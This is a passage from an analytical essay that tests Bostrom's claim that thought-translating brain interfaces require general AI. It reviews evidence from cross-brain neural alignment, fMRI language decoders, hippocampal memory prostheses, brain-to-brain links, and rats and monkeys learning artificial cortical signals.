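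This weakens the support that Bostrom's argument gets from the claim that meaning is holistic. If a pattern stands for a face because of how it relates to other patterns, those patterns can be in quite different places in two brains while the relations among them stay the same, and a rotation needs only the relations. *Hyperalignment* (Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2020) defines information as the relationships among patterns and reports that these are similar across brains, though they are far from identical. Within small areas of cortex, the correlation between two people's sets of relationships averaged only 0.32 after alignment, though some of the shortfall is presumably due to noise.

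*A Common, High-Dimensional Model of the Representational Space* (Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2011) reported the method's first large test. The team showed the film *Raiders of the Lost Ark* to 21 people in a functional MRI (fMRI) scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. The team took 1,000 voxels from a region that responds to faces and objects, worked out each person's rotation from half of the film, and tested it on the other half. Given 18 seconds of one person's activity, a program had to pick the right scene from more than a thousand alternatives, using only other people's recordings. It succeeded 70.6% of the time, compared with 32.0% when the team matched the brains by anatomy alone and less than 1% for guessing.

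The rotations also worked for still pictures. A classifier trained on other people's brain data identified which of seven kinds of face or object a person was viewing with 63.9% accuracy, compared with 63.2% for one trained on the person's own data.

The number of possible patterns was a much less serious obstacle to learning a mapping in this experiment than it had seemed. Haxby's team compressed the 1,000 voxels to 35 dimensions and still identified 68.3% of the scenes. But the number of dimensions needed depended on what people were looking at. Nine were enough for pictures of six animal species and twelve for the faces and objects, but neither set worked well for the film. Nobody knows how many dimensions it would take to cover everything a physicist can think about.

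The examples also have to be varied. Suppose the researchers had shown the scientist and her colleague only the face, at (2, 0) for her, and a dog, at (1, 0). These points lie on one line, so two rules fit them equally well: the quarter turn, and the quarter turn followed by a reflection. One rule puts the shoe at (−1, 1) and the other puts it at (1, 1). Haxby's team had this problem when they based the alignment on still pictures instead of the film. The alignment worked for those pictures but transferred poorly to the film. An alignment based on familiar superconductors might similarly fail for a theory that differs from them in a way the examples didn't cover.

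### The same movement in different animals

fMRI cannot show whether alignment works at the level of individual cells, because each voxel averages over many neurons. In *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*, Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023) used electrodes to record from the motor cortex of three monkeys reaching for eight targets. Because no neuron in one monkey has an exact counterpart in another, they reduced each recording to its ten main patterns of joint activity and looked for weighted combinations of those patterns that rose and fell together in both animals.

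The best combinations were nearly as strongly correlated between two monkeys as between two sets of trials from the same monkey. A decoder trained on one monkey could then predict a second monkey's hand movements almost as well as a decoder trained on the second monkey. While a monkey waited for permission to reach, a classifier trained on a different monkey could usually identify which target the waiting monkey was planning to reach for. Such planning is a modest form of thought, and it carried over between brains by a linear rule.

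The match depended on the animals doing the same thing. Neural activity matched less well between two related tasks performed by one monkey than between two monkeys performing the same task. Mice, whose movements varied more from trial to trial, also matched each other less well than monkeys did. The team could train pairs of artificial networks to behave alike while their internal activity differed, so similar behaviour isn't enough by itself. Safaie and colleagues think the animals match because members of a species share a programme of brain development. The scientist and a machine would not share such a programme.

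### Moving a language decoder to a new person

Alignment has also changed what researchers can do with language decoders. According to NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words*, an fMRI decoder that produced continuous text failed on anyone but the person it was trained on, which looked like a privacy safeguard. Two of its developers, Tang and Huth, then reported a way around this limit in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (2024).

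Their decoder decodes meaning rather than attempted speech. It proposes sequences of words, predicts the brain activity each would cause, and keeps those whose predictions best fit the recording. Training it normally takes many hours of stories. To adapt it to a new person, Tang and Huth played 70 minutes of stories to that person and to two people they had already studied at length. They fitted a linear map from the new person's brain activity to the others', then used the others' decoders. This method scored 9.2 standard deviations above chance, compared with 15.3 for a decoder trained on ten hours of data from the new person.

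Silent films worked almost as well as stories for fitting the rule, with a score of 8.3. The rule therefore captured something that pictures and words have in common, and the new person didn't need to hear any sentences during the alignment. Airhart (2025), in *AI Brain Decoder Moves Closer to Real-World Use for People With Aphasia*, reports that the later version needs about an hour of training instead of 16 hours.

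The output is a loose paraphrase. Live Science's *AI 'brain decoder' can read a person's thoughts* gives an example in which the speaker in a story was a waitress at an ice cream parlour who did not know where she wanted to be, only that it was not there. The transferred decoder produced a passage about a boring job that involved taking orders. That is impressive for a decoder aligned with silent films, but it omits the ice cream parlour and the speaker's uncertainty about what she wanted instead. An interface that lost this much detail could not convey a theory of superconductivity.

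*Mapping and decoding semantic representations in aphasia after stroke* (Tang, Millanski and colleagues, 2025) tested the approach on two people whose strokes had caused aphasia, an impairment of language. The decoders recovered the gist of new films and stories, although one participant had severe difficulty speaking and understanding. The approach could eventually help people who know what they mean but cannot find the words.

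The new person does not even have to see the same material as the others. Wang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion without shared stimuli*, start with a decoder *D* that turns a second person's brain activity into a numerical description of a picture. They then train a converter Φ on a first person's activity *x<sub>i</sub>* by minimizing

Σ‖*v<sub>i</sub>* − *D*(Φ(*x<sub>i</sub>*))‖²,

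where *v<sub>i</sub>* describes the picture that the first person actually saw. (The full version weights several layers of description.) The two people can look at entirely different pictures, because the description connects them. It worked for 94 pairs of people from different laboratories who had no pictures in common. But somebody still has to know what the first person was looking at. A private idea has no such label.

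Researchers have also begun to pool brain recordings from many people. Wang (2025) mapped recordings from 159 people, in four languages, into the internal space of a single multilingual language model. *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* (Tang and Huth, 2026) combined a model built from other people's recordings with data recorded from a new person during 24 minutes of stories to map which concepts activate which parts of that person's cortex. The resulting map captured most of the detail in one based on five hours of the person's own data.

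The table shows how much data the new person had to provide in each case.

| Study | Data from the new person | What transferred | Compared with a model built for that person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haxby and colleagues, 2011 | 110 minutes of film | Recognising seven kinds of face and object | 63.9% correct, against 63.2% |
| Tang and Huth, 2024 | 70 minutes of stories or silent film | Decoding the gist of a story | 60% of the score with stories, 54% with film |
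| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | 40 minutes to 13 hours of pictures | Reconstructing a picture | Perceptible images after about an hour, nearly as good after 13 |
| Tang and Huth, 2026 | 24 minutes of stories | Mapping concepts onto cortex | Most of the detail of a five-hour map |

An hour or so is not long, but the result is rough. When Tang and Huth listed the 20 words that should most strongly activate each voxel, the transferred map and the five-hour map agreed on slightly more than 10% of them, or about two words in 20. That is far above the 0.19% expected by chance, and the five-hour map has errors of its own.

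Adding more people also has limits. Most of the benefit in Tang and Huth's maps came from the first two reference participants. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) found that recording each person for longer improved decoding more than recording more people, at least with eight participants and 13.5 hours from each. It also found that decoders captured grammar better than meaning and had more trouble with sentences rich in meaning, which are the ones a scientist would most want to exchange.

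Reviewers of *Modality-Agnostic Decoding of Vision and Language from fMRI* warned that a decoder that works for both pictures and text is not necessarily detecting an abstract idea. People may imagine a scene as they read about it, or silently name what they see. If so, the decoder could be relying on mental pictures and inner speech, and might work much less well on thoughts that involve neither.

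### A code that changes over time

A mapping between two brains may also go out of date because of representational drift, in which a brain's code slowly changes while its abilities stay the same. Schoonover and colleagues (2021) tracked neurons in the part of the mouse brain that handles smell. A classifier trained to recognise odours from one day's activity did little better than chance on the same neurons 32 days later. The drift slowed when mice smelled an odour every day and sped up again when the daily exposure stopped.

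Drift is less of a problem in some cases. Casey Harrell's speech signals stayed fairly stable, and Gallego and colleagues reported in 2020 that, after alignment, the joint patterns of activity in monkeys' motor cortex remained recognisable for up to two years, even as the individual neurons in the recordings changed. The same mathematics used to match activity between two animals can also match recordings taken from one animal at different times.

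An interface that carries ideas would probably need regular recalibration to correct for drift. This is inconvenient but does not obviously require general AI. Recalibration is harder for rarely used ideas, and most of a scientist's knowledge goes unused on any given day. If the mouse result applies to ideas, the patterns for seldom-used concepts may drift fastest, and a calibration session would also be least likely to supply fresh examples of those concepts.

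### A prosthesis for the hippocampus

The experiments so far only read from brains. The rat implant that Bostrom discusses both reads and writes, and it is closer to a translating interface than those experiments are, although it connects two parts of one brain. *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* explains that a device of this kind has internal brain signals at both ends, whereas a prosthetic arm or an artificial ear has the outside world at one end.

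When the hippocampus forms a new memory, signals pass from an area called CA3 to one called CA1. In 2011 Berger and colleagues used a mathematical model to predict CA1 activity from CA3 activity, and then stimulated CA1 with the predicted pattern. *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* (Deadwyler, Berger and colleagues, 2013) describes the task, in which a rat pressed whichever of two levers appeared, waited up to a minute, and then had to press the other one to get water.

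The researchers compared trials on which the rat later chose correctly with those on which it chose wrongly. Correct choices tended to follow a distinctive "strong" pattern in CA1 at the moment the rat first pressed the lever. When the implant supplied this pattern within about 50 milliseconds of detecting the matching activity in CA3, trained rats remembered the lever better than they did without it. The same stimulation three seconds later had no effect, and scrambled patterns sometimes made performance worse. When the researchers disrupted the connection with a drug, the implant restored some of the rats' ability to remember the lever.

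The model learned the mapping from examples, so nobody had to understand how a rat remembers a lever. This counts against Bostrom's claim that a translator requires a detailed understanding of neural computation. However, the mapping only had to distinguish left from right.

Deadwyler's team then connected pairs of rats. Six experienced "donors" supplied patterns to five "recipients" that knew the routine but had never faced a long delay. Recipients stimulated with a donor's pattern chose correctly more often after delays of 8, 12 and 16 seconds, though still less often than fully trained rats. The team calls this a transfer of memory. But the recipient had just seen and pressed the same lever as the donor, so the stimulation seems to have strengthened a memory the recipient was already forming.

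The team also sent the donor's pattern to the corresponding electrodes in the recipient without learning any mapping between the two brains. This worked, which it should not have if every brain had a code entirely its own. Rats' codes for left and right may be alike, or the useful part of the pattern may have been coarser than a particular memory. The controls with scrambled and delayed stimulation rule out a simple increase in alertness, but they do not fully settle which explanation is right.

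### From rats to patients

*Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Hampson, Song and colleagues, 2018) reported the first human trial. The participants were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus so that doctors could locate the source of their seizures. As in the rats, a model predicted CA1 activity from CA3 activity in real time, and the system stimulated CA1 based on the prediction. Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) reported that memory performance rose by 35 to 37% over baseline and described the stimulation as based on the patient's own "code" for memory.

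The word "code" can mislead here, because the model contained no information about what the patient was trying to remember. It strengthened whatever CA3 was passing on, so it was useful for any picture but could not have inserted one the researchers chose. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory*, a 2022 follow-up, extended the approach to patients with a history of head impacts or brain injury.

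In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) tried to write specific content. They recorded neural activity in 14 epilepsy patients as they looked at pictures of animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles. For each patient and category, a model derived a fixed stimulation pattern meant to represent only that category. They later applied a pattern for four seconds while the patient looked at a new picture, and tested recognition 15 to 75 minutes afterwards.

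Matching stimulation significantly improved memory in nine of the 67 combinations of patient and category and worsened it in five. If the team used the conventional 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about three significant results. Each combination included only six or seven stimulated trials, so the study had roughly a 10% chance of detecting a real effect in any one of them. The most encouraging results came from patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, among whom gains outnumbered losses by nine to two.

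The control condition is more relevant to translation. With the wrong category's pattern, such as the one for buildings during a picture of a plant, memory still improved in seven combinations and worsened in nine. Roeder and colleagues conclude that their patterns were less specific than they had intended. They suspect that the pictures contributed, since someone shown a house beside a tree may attend to the tree. Whatever the cause, the experiment gives little reason to think that the stimulation encoded the category "plant" in anyone's hippocampus.

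Bostrom had asked how well the rat method would scale to more memories. On this evidence it scales poorly so far, since the patterns already began to overlap when the number of items rose from two levers to five categories. The 2018 trial avoided the problem by leaving the content to the patient's own brain, which is sensible for a medical device but doesn't help someone who wants to receive new content.

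He also asked whether better performance on the task might come with some unnoticed harm, such as a reduced ability to generalise. The rats did better than he feared in one respect, since those that received stimulation on some trials gradually improved on the unstimulated trials too over 15 sessions. But these trials involved the same two levers, and several of Roeder's patients remembered some categories less well with stimulation than without it.

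Bostrom also asked how much harder the method would be in regions with a less convenient layout. Signals pass from CA3 to CA1 mostly in one direction, while much of the cortex is full of feedback loops. Deadwyler and colleagues mention applying their model to the prefrontal cortex of monkeys, so the method can work elsewhere. But the experimenters could still find the good patterns by sorting the animals' choices into right and wrong, which can't be done with a physicist's half-formed idea.

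Bostrom also wondered whether people would benefit, since unlike rats they can use pen and paper. For now, a notebook would help a healthy person much more than a memory device would. *Advances in neuroprostheses* calls these devices "still largely exploratory", and *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, another review from 2026, argues that they need new electrodes, computing hardware and control systems designed together. Roeder told Physics World, in *Neural prosthetic aims to boost memory*, that most interfaces rely on the brain to make sense of the input, whereas this team wants to match what the brain is already doing. Matching the brain's activity is more ambitious, and its difficulties are a reason to take seriously the strategy of letting the brain interpret the input.

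### Sending messages from brain to brain

Some experiments have sent a brain information it did not already have. In 2013 Pais-Vieira and colleagues connected pairs of rats through electrodes in their brains. One rat saw a light that showed which of two levers to press. A computer compared this rat's brain activity with a template and used the result to set the number of electrical pulses delivered to the other rat's motor cortex. The second rat had to choose a lever from the pulses alone. In one demonstration the first rat was in Brazil and the second in the United States.

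The second rats chose correctly about 70% of the time at best. With two equally likely levers, that accuracy corresponds to 1 − *H*(0.7), or about 0.12 bits per choice, where *H* is the entropy of a choice with those odds. The second rats had also learned beforehand what the pulses meant, so they received something closer to one of two familiar cues than to the first rat's neural code.

BrainNet, which Jiang, Stocco and colleagues described in 2019, connected people without surgery. Two "senders" watched a game similar to Tetris and decided whether the falling block should rotate. Each answered by looking at one of two lights that flickered at different rates, and an EEG system detected which one. A third person, who could not see where the block had to fit, then received each answer as a magnetic pulse that produced a perceived flash of light for "rotate" and no flash for "don't rotate".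 Five groups of three people averaged 81% correct. Each answer could carry at most 1 bit, and a yes-or-no choice that is right 81% of the time conveys about 0.3 bits.

The receivers also learned to trust the more accurate sender when the researchers deliberately made the other one unreliable. This is a good result about cooperation, but the senders could have conveyed the same information with any simple signal. As in the rat experiment, people had agreed on the signal in advance, so the device never had to translate one neural code into another.

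Wang, Ho and colleagues suggest that a better system could build on their converter. The converter could predict the pattern that a picture would cause in the receiver's brain, and stimulation could then reproduce it. But the prediction would be in voxels, and many different arrangements of firing neurons produce the same average activity in a voxel, so whoever built the stimulator would have to choose among them.

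### Matching a brain with a language model

In the example of the scientist and her superconductors, the sender is a machine, so only her half of the mapping depends on electrodes or scanners. Researchers commonly study mappings between a brain and a language model by giving a person and the model the same story. For each word, the model produces a list of numbers (768 in one model that Tang and Huth used), and a linear rule predicts each voxel's activity from that list.

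In 2021 Schrimpf and colleagues reported that the best language models predicted nearly all the variation in one fMRI dataset that was not noise. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) reports that language models match brain areas that respond to the same concept in words and in pictures. It also cites evidence that making a model more brain-like can improve its performance, and that models can help researchers choose stimuli that produce a targeted level of brain activity. Researchers can therefore use a model to influence a brain in a planned way, but they do so through the person's eyes or ears, and they control how strongly an area responds rather than what the person thinks.

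High scores need the same caution here as in the EEG studies that decoded sentences from noise. In 2024, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues re-examined the dataset behind some of the best results. Brain activity changes slowly, and dividing recordings at random can put moments a few seconds apart in both the training and test sets. With such a split, a feature that recorded only which moments were close together predicted the test data better than the language models did. Fairer tests still find a weaker match between models and brains.

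A language model could serve as a common code between people. Wang's model, which maps the brains of 159 people into one shared space, is a start on half of this. Mapping from the shared space into each brain would require stimulation that nobody can yet provide.

Translation between AI models is further along. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha and colleagues trained a program to convert one model's text embeddings into another's without any matched pairs of passages. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a model assigns to passages of text so that similar passages get similar numbers. The converted embeddings reached a similarity of up to 0.92 with the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The program relied on the overall arrangement of the embeddings, much as someone might match two unlabelled maps of the same coastline by its shape.

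Nobody had to explain either model's code, and the converter was nothing like a general AI. This result is probably the best evidence that a narrow system can learn to translate meaning between two complicated codes. It is also the most favourable case, because the models had learned from similar collections of human writing, the recordings had no noise, and the researchers could produce as many examples as they liked.

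### Matching codes and passing on a new thought

A strong correlation between two codes shows that both systems respond to the same things in corresponding ways, but not that either can learn something from the other. Two thermometers in the same room agree almost perfectly without exchanging any information. In the alignment experiments, both people had watched the film or heard the stories, or a decoder had turned one person's activity into text for researchers to read. The recipient rats had already pressed the lever. The brain-to-brain links did deliver new information, but through a signal that the receiver had learned to interpret.

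A convincing experiment would have to combine the two. Researchers could pick one of 1,024 familiar compounds at random, show it to the colleague, and stimulate the scientist's brain using a mapping fitted only to other compounds. If the scientist could reliably name the right compound without having practiced with the stimulation, the interface would have carried 10 bits of meaning from one neural code into another. If the mapping came from an ordinary learned program, this would refute the strongest reading of Bostrom's claim.

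Even then, the interface would only have selected a concept she already had. A new theory may contain distinctions she has never made. Suppose the machine describes materials along three dimensions and she has concepts for only two. A mapping into her space has to drop the third number, so the materials (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 5) both become (1, 1). Training the machine to fit her brain more closely would not help, because the machine that fit best would also ignore the third dimension.

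## Whether the brain can learn to interpret a device's signals by itself

The scientist has no concept for the machine's third dimension, but she might acquire one, since people learn new distinctions throughout their lives. A simple interface would rely on that ability. For example, it might turn each of the machine's numbers into stimulation at a fixed site, and her brain would gradually learn what each site stood for, much as an infant learns to see. The engineers would not need to understand her neural code, so Bostrom's reason for calling the interface AI-complete would not apply.

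### Bostrom's eyes-and-ears reply

On page 48 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers whether the brain could learn to interpret a device's signals by itself. He objects that this would gain very little, not that it would fail or require general AI. If a scientist's brain can learn to find patterns in an arbitrary stream of data sent to her cortex, it can presumably learn to find them in the same stream shown to her eyes or played to her ears, without surgery. The dispute about simple interfaces is therefore mostly about what advantage they would have over a screen.

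*Prosthetic connectivity*, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, gives a reason to expect a difference between electrodes and a screen, although it does not mention Bostrom. Suppose the machine produces 10,000 changing numbers, and a screen shows each one as a small square of varying brightness. If the numbers have no natural layout in space, the screen would look like static. To use one number, the scientist has to find its square, look at it and keep attending to it. Whenever her eyes move, the square falls on a different part of her retina and excites different neurons. An electrode stimulates the same few neurons every time, so other parts of her brain could learn to use that number whenever they needed it.

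Benson-Tilsen also suggests sending such data to areas beyond the early visual cortex, which may be too specialised for vision to handle anything else well. An implant might also deliver more values at each point than the eye can. Colour vision assigns roughly three values to each point of a two-dimensional image. If a theory assigned seven values to each point on a crystal's surface, an implant might present all seven at once. He accepts that a display might also convey them, for example by showing them in turn. He thinks an implant for seeing a compass or infrared light would not be worth brain surgery.

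The argument about fixed places is strong against screens but weaker against the skin. A small motor sewn into a vest always vibrates against the same patch of skin, and the wearer does not have to look for it. The inner ear also sorts sounds by place, because each frequency excites its own stretch of tissue. However, neighbouring vibrations blur together, so the skin can carry far fewer separate signals than a dense implant might. The implant's advantage therefore depends on whether a brain can learn to use thousands of separate signals, perhaps in areas that do not normally receive sensory input. Experiments so far have used far fewer signals, mostly in sensory areas.

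### Learning an arbitrary code

Engineers can try to imitate the brain's own signals or leave the brain to learn unfamiliar ones. *Rhesus monkeys learn to control a directional-key inspired brain machine interface* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) places decoders on a spectrum between these two approaches. The same choice arises when a device sends signals into the brain, and most researchers working on artificial touch have tried imitation.

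Dadarlat, O'Doherty and Sabes (2015), in *A learning–based approach to artificial sensory feedback leads to optimal integration*, taught two monkeys an arbitrary code. Each monkey had to reach for a target it could not see. Eight electrodes in the part of the cortex that handles touch and body position signaled the direction and distance from its fingertip to the target. The team assigned the electrodes eight evenly spaced directions, regardless of what the nearby neurons normally responded to. For a target in direction *θ*, the pulse rate at an electrode with direction *φ* varied with cos(*θ* − *φ*), so an electrode pulsed faster the closer its direction was to *θ*. The distance to the target scaled all eight rates together.

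The monkeys first learned the task by watching a field of moving dots, whose direction and speed gave the same information as the stimulation would later. The researchers then added the stimulation and made the dots less reliable, until only 20 to 25% of them moved together. With some further instruction, the monkeys learned to reach using the stimulation alone. The table shows the share of the variation in their first movements that the target's true position explained, where 1 would be perfect.

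| Measure | Monkey D | Monkey F |
|---|---|---|
| Direction, from stimulation | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Direction, from reliable dots | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Distance, from stimulation (near half, far half) | 0.11, 0.49 | 0.43, 0.47 |
| Distance, from reliable dots (near half, far half) | 0.18, 0.37 | 0.72, 0.75 |

The monkeys got nearly as much information about direction from eight electrodes as from their eyes. They also combined the two signals well. If the dots give an estimate with variance *σ<sub>v</sub>*² and the stimulation gives an independent one with variance *σ<sub>s</sub>*², the best weighted average has a variance of

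*σ<sub>v</sub>*²*σ<sub>s</sub>*² / (*σ<sub>v</sub>*² + *σ<sub>s</sub>*²).

Optimally combining two equally good estimates gives one with half the variance of either. The monkeys came close to this optimum. They had learned both what the stimulation meant and how much to rely on it, giving it more weight when the dots were unclear and less when they were clear.

The training method would be hard to copy for a scientific theory, because the stimulation changed in step with the dots, which the monkeys already understood. The monkeys began to benefit from both signals together before they could use the stimulation alone, which Dadarlat and colleagues take as evidence that much of the learning came from this correlation. A new theory has no obvious equivalent of the dots, and a scientist who already had a signal with the same content that she could understand would hardly need the implant.

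### Rats that respond to infrared light

Animals can also learn to use information that their senses do not provide. Thomson, Carra and Nicolelis (2013), in *Perceiving invisible light through a somatosensory cortical prosthesis*, first trained six rats to poke their noses into whichever of three ports was lit. They then attached a detector for infrared light, which rats cannot see, to each rat's head and connected it to electrodes in the area of cortex that responds to the whiskers. The electrodes delivered pulses faster as the detected light grew stronger, up to 400 a second.

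At first the rats poked the ports at random, and sometimes scratched their faces when the pulses came. They took an average of 26 days to learn to find the infrared source by sweeping their heads from side to side. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 93%, compared with 33% for guessing. When the team left the infrared light on but turned off the stimulation, accuracy fell from 69% to 8% in the two rats tested, mainly because they stopped choosing a port at all. The rats also did worse when the pulse rate stayed constant, so they had been using the strength of the light as well as its presence.

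In two rats trained to use the new signal, 63 of the 76 neurons that Thomson and colleagues recorded still responded to the whiskers, and 52 of those 63 also responded to the stimulation. This is encouraging for adding a signal without losing an existing ability, although the experiment did not test whether the rats could still use their whiskers as well as before.

Rats learned to use later versions much faster. *Embedding a Panoramic Representation of Infrared Light* (Hartmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2016) used four detectors that together covered every direction, and rats learned to locate the infrared source in less than four days. They learned more quickly when the layout of the signals matched the layout of the whiskers. When the researchers swapped the left and right detectors, the rats turned the wrong way at first but adapted within a day or two, according to Neuronline's *Augmenting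 the Senses*.

Experience with a similar task helps even more. *Cortical Neuroprosthesis Merges Visible and Invisible Light Without Impairing Native Sensory Function* reports that rats with electrodes in the visual cortex typically learned the infrared task on their first day if they had already practised choosing between visible lights. Without that practice, they learned no faster than rats with electrodes in the whisker area. The first-day learners presumably knew what kind of information to expect and only had to connect it to a new signal. A scientist encountering an unfamiliar theory would lack much of that advantage.

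These animals received little information compared with what language conveys. A choice among three ports that is right 93% of the time conveys about 1.1 bits if errors are split evenly between the two wrong ports. Trained rats took about 1.3 seconds to respond, so the rate was a little under 1 bit per second. The detectors and electrodes could have carried more, but the rats didn't need more for the task.

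In 2025, Wu and colleagues at Northwestern University tested more complex signals in mice. They genetically modified neurons to respond to light, then stimulated them through the skull with an array of tiny lamps placed under the scalp. The mice learned to distinguish a target sequence of light patterns across four regions of the cortex from many other sequences, and chose a port accordingly to get a reward. This task resembles reading symbols more than following a signal that rises and falls does. But the mice only had to recognise one target sequence, whereas a reader has to link thousands of words to different meanings.

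### Familiar and unfamiliar patterns of activity

Grasping a new concept may require the scientist's neurons to fire in combinations they have never produced before. Researchers have measured how readily a brain can do this by having monkeys control a cursor through implants in the motor cortex. These experiments concern the brain's output, but they let researchers specify exactly which patterns an animal needs and check whether it produces them.

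Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, recorded 85 to 91 signals from each of two monkeys, one signal per electrode. The activity of neurons with shared connections tends to rise and fall together, so about ten dimensions captured most of the joint activity. The team calls this smaller space the intrinsic manifold.

Suppose two neurons always fire at equal rates, *A* and *B*, and the cursor moves right at a speed of *A* + *B*. If researchers change the rule so that the cursor moves left at that speed, the monkey can still control it with familiar firing patterns. If they instead make the speed *A* − *B*, the cursor stays still until the monkey learns to make the two neurons fire at different rates. The changes in the experiment were less extreme, and the team chose them so that both types disrupted control equally at first.

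The monkeys generally regained good control within a few hundred attempts when the new rule used familiar combinations, but mostly failed when it required new ones. The team analysed 42 sessions of the first type and 54 of the second. The monkeys did not get better at learning new rules during the study. A later analysis by Golub and colleagues, described in Simons Foundation's *Neural ‘Recycling’ Key to Short-Term Learning* (2018), found that over a few hours monkeys reuse their old patterns for new purposes.

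More time can overcome this limit. Oby and colleagues reported in 2019 that monkeys had learned rules requiring new patterns, and the patent application *Method of Incremental Training to Create New Patterns of Physiological Control Signals* (2021) describes the training. It took 6 to 16 days and moved gradually from a familiar rule *M* to an unfamiliar rule *M*′. Each intermediate rule was

(1 − *a*/5)*M* + (*a*/5)*M*′,

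with *a* rising through 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4.5 before the monkey faced *M*′ itself. Several days of practice without the intermediate rules produced inconsistent learning, and going through all of them in one day did not work either.

To check that the patterns were new, the researchers calculated how fast the cursor could have moved in each direction under the unfamiliar rule if the monkey had used only its old patterns. After training, the cursor often exceeded these speeds. Some of the gains came from neurons firing together in combinations outside the original manifold. *De Novo Brain-Computer Interfacing Deforms Manifold of Populational Neural Activity Patterns* (Iwama, Zhang and Ushiba, 2022) reports that the manifold also changed in people learning to control an interface, though scalp recordings are much coarser than those from electrodes in the cortex.

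In *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, Ganguly and Carmena (2009) found that such control, once learned, became stable, easy to recall and resistant to interference. This helps answer the worry about representational drift, at least for a skill the user practises.

The order of activity patterns may be harder to change. In 2025 Oby, Degenhart and colleagues challenged monkeys to produce natural sequences of neural activity in reverse (*Dynamical constraints on neural population activity*). According to Pecchia's *The One-Way Paths of Neural Population Activity*, the monkeys could not do it even when they could see what was required and would have been rewarded. *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained* (Orsborn, 2025) suggests that these sequences may both reflect and constrain how the brain computes. But the experiment covered only one to two hours, and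 new combinations of activity also looked nearly impossible on that timescale until other monkeys had a week or two to learn them.

Sadtler and colleagues speculate that recombining familiar ideas might use patterns within the manifold, while creating new kinds of idea might require patterns outside it. If so, the scientist might learn a new combination of known concepts within hours but need weeks of graded training to learn a new kind of concept. Researchers could design the monkeys' lessons by averaging two rules because they knew both rules exactly. To lead a physicist from an old theory to a new one, a teacher has to know what the physicist already believes and where she is confused. With a simple interface, the teacher may therefore need general intelligence even if the implant does not.

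### Sending the data through an intact sense

Sensory substitution, which presents information from one sense through another, partly tests Bostrom's reply. In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues described a chair with 400 vibrating points against the sitter's back. A video camera controlled the points, so the vibrations formed a rough picture of the scene. After training, blind people could recognise common objects through the chair. They did much better when they moved the camera themselves, and came to experience the objects as being in front of them instead of on their skin.

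Thomson and colleagues describe their infrared experiment as applying the same logic directly to the cortex. They also mention a study in which some people came to experience touch as visual after training with a substitution device. The rats could not report what the infrared felt like, and in the post *I can feel the light*, Thomson explains that the team deliberately took no position on whether the rats felt a touch or something new.

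Neither line of research includes the comparison that would settle the dispute. For instance, the infrared detector could have driven a vibrator against some rats' whiskers and electrodes in the cortex of others, with the same training for both. If both groups had learned equally fast, the electrodes would have added nothing in this task. The team's controls, which removed the stimulation or held it constant, show that the rats used the stimulation, but not that it had to reach the cortex directly. Until someone runs such a comparison with many signals at once, Bostrom's reply is the simpler view, since substitution devices already work and require no surgery.

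Braille shows that people can learn to get abstract information through an arbitrary code on the skin. A blind physicist can read about superconductivity by touch. However, the dots stand for letters in a language the reader already knows, and learning Braille does not teach anyone physics. An implant could presumably transmit Braille too, with the same limitation.

Cochlear implants stimulate the hearing nerve directly, with around 20 electrodes. Adults who lost their hearing after learning to speak often understand speech well within months of receiving one, although the sound is crude and may seem unnatural at first. Adults who were born deaf and receive an implant late usually gain much less. Adults can thus be very good at linking a strange signal to categories they already have, such as the sounds of their language, but much worse at forming those categories from the signal. This weakens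 the comparison with an infant, who forms the categories when the brain changes far more easily, using circuits that evolved for the task.

### Brains that grow together

The two halves of the human brain already communicate without a translator. The corpus callosum joins them, and Benson-Tilsen cites a figure of more than 200 million nerve fibres, with signals crossing in a few milliseconds. The fibres only carry pulses, yet they let people easily name an object whose image reaches only the right half of the brain, even though the left half usually controls speech. When surgeons cut the fibres to treat severe epilepsy, patients may be unable to name such an object.

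Bostrom's translation argument has a gap. He says thoughts can cross between brains only through a shared language or an interface that converts them. The two halves of a brain need neither, because they have learned to use each other's signals. Two separate brains might in principle do the same. But the halves share one body and one set of experiences and have been connected since early in development, whereas an adult and a machine would start without any of this.

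Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins born in Canada in 2006, are the closest known example of such a link between two people. Their heads are joined, and a bridge of tissue connects their thalami, which relay most sensory signals to the cortex. In 2011, the journalist Susan Dominus reported in The New York Times Magazine that their family had noticed Tatiana, who disliked ketchup, trying to scrape it off her own tongue when only Krista was eating it. Relatives and film-makers have also described one twin identifying things that only the other could see, and the two communicating without speaking.

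Very little of this evidence comes from controlled tests. When the twins were two, their neurosurgeon, Douglas Cochrane, covered one girl's eyes and flashed a light at the other. Electrodes on the first girl's scalp recorded a response from the visual part of her brain. This is good evidence that a signal crossed between the twins, but it doesn't show what she experienced. The demonstrations with objects are more striking but harder to interpret, because one twin might get clues from a whisper, a relative's reaction or a small movement of the other's head. A careful test would choose pictures at random, hide them from everyone near the twin who has to answer, and repeat the task many times. No such test appears to have been published.

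If the twins' family's reports are right, a brain can make sense of signals from another brain without a device to translate them. The most specific reports concern taste, touch and sight. Claims about shared thoughts are much less certain, since twins who have spent every moment together may often guess what the other is thinking. The twins' brains have also been connected since before birth, so the case is weak evidence about what an adult brain could learn from a new connection.

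### Designs that rely on the brain to adapt

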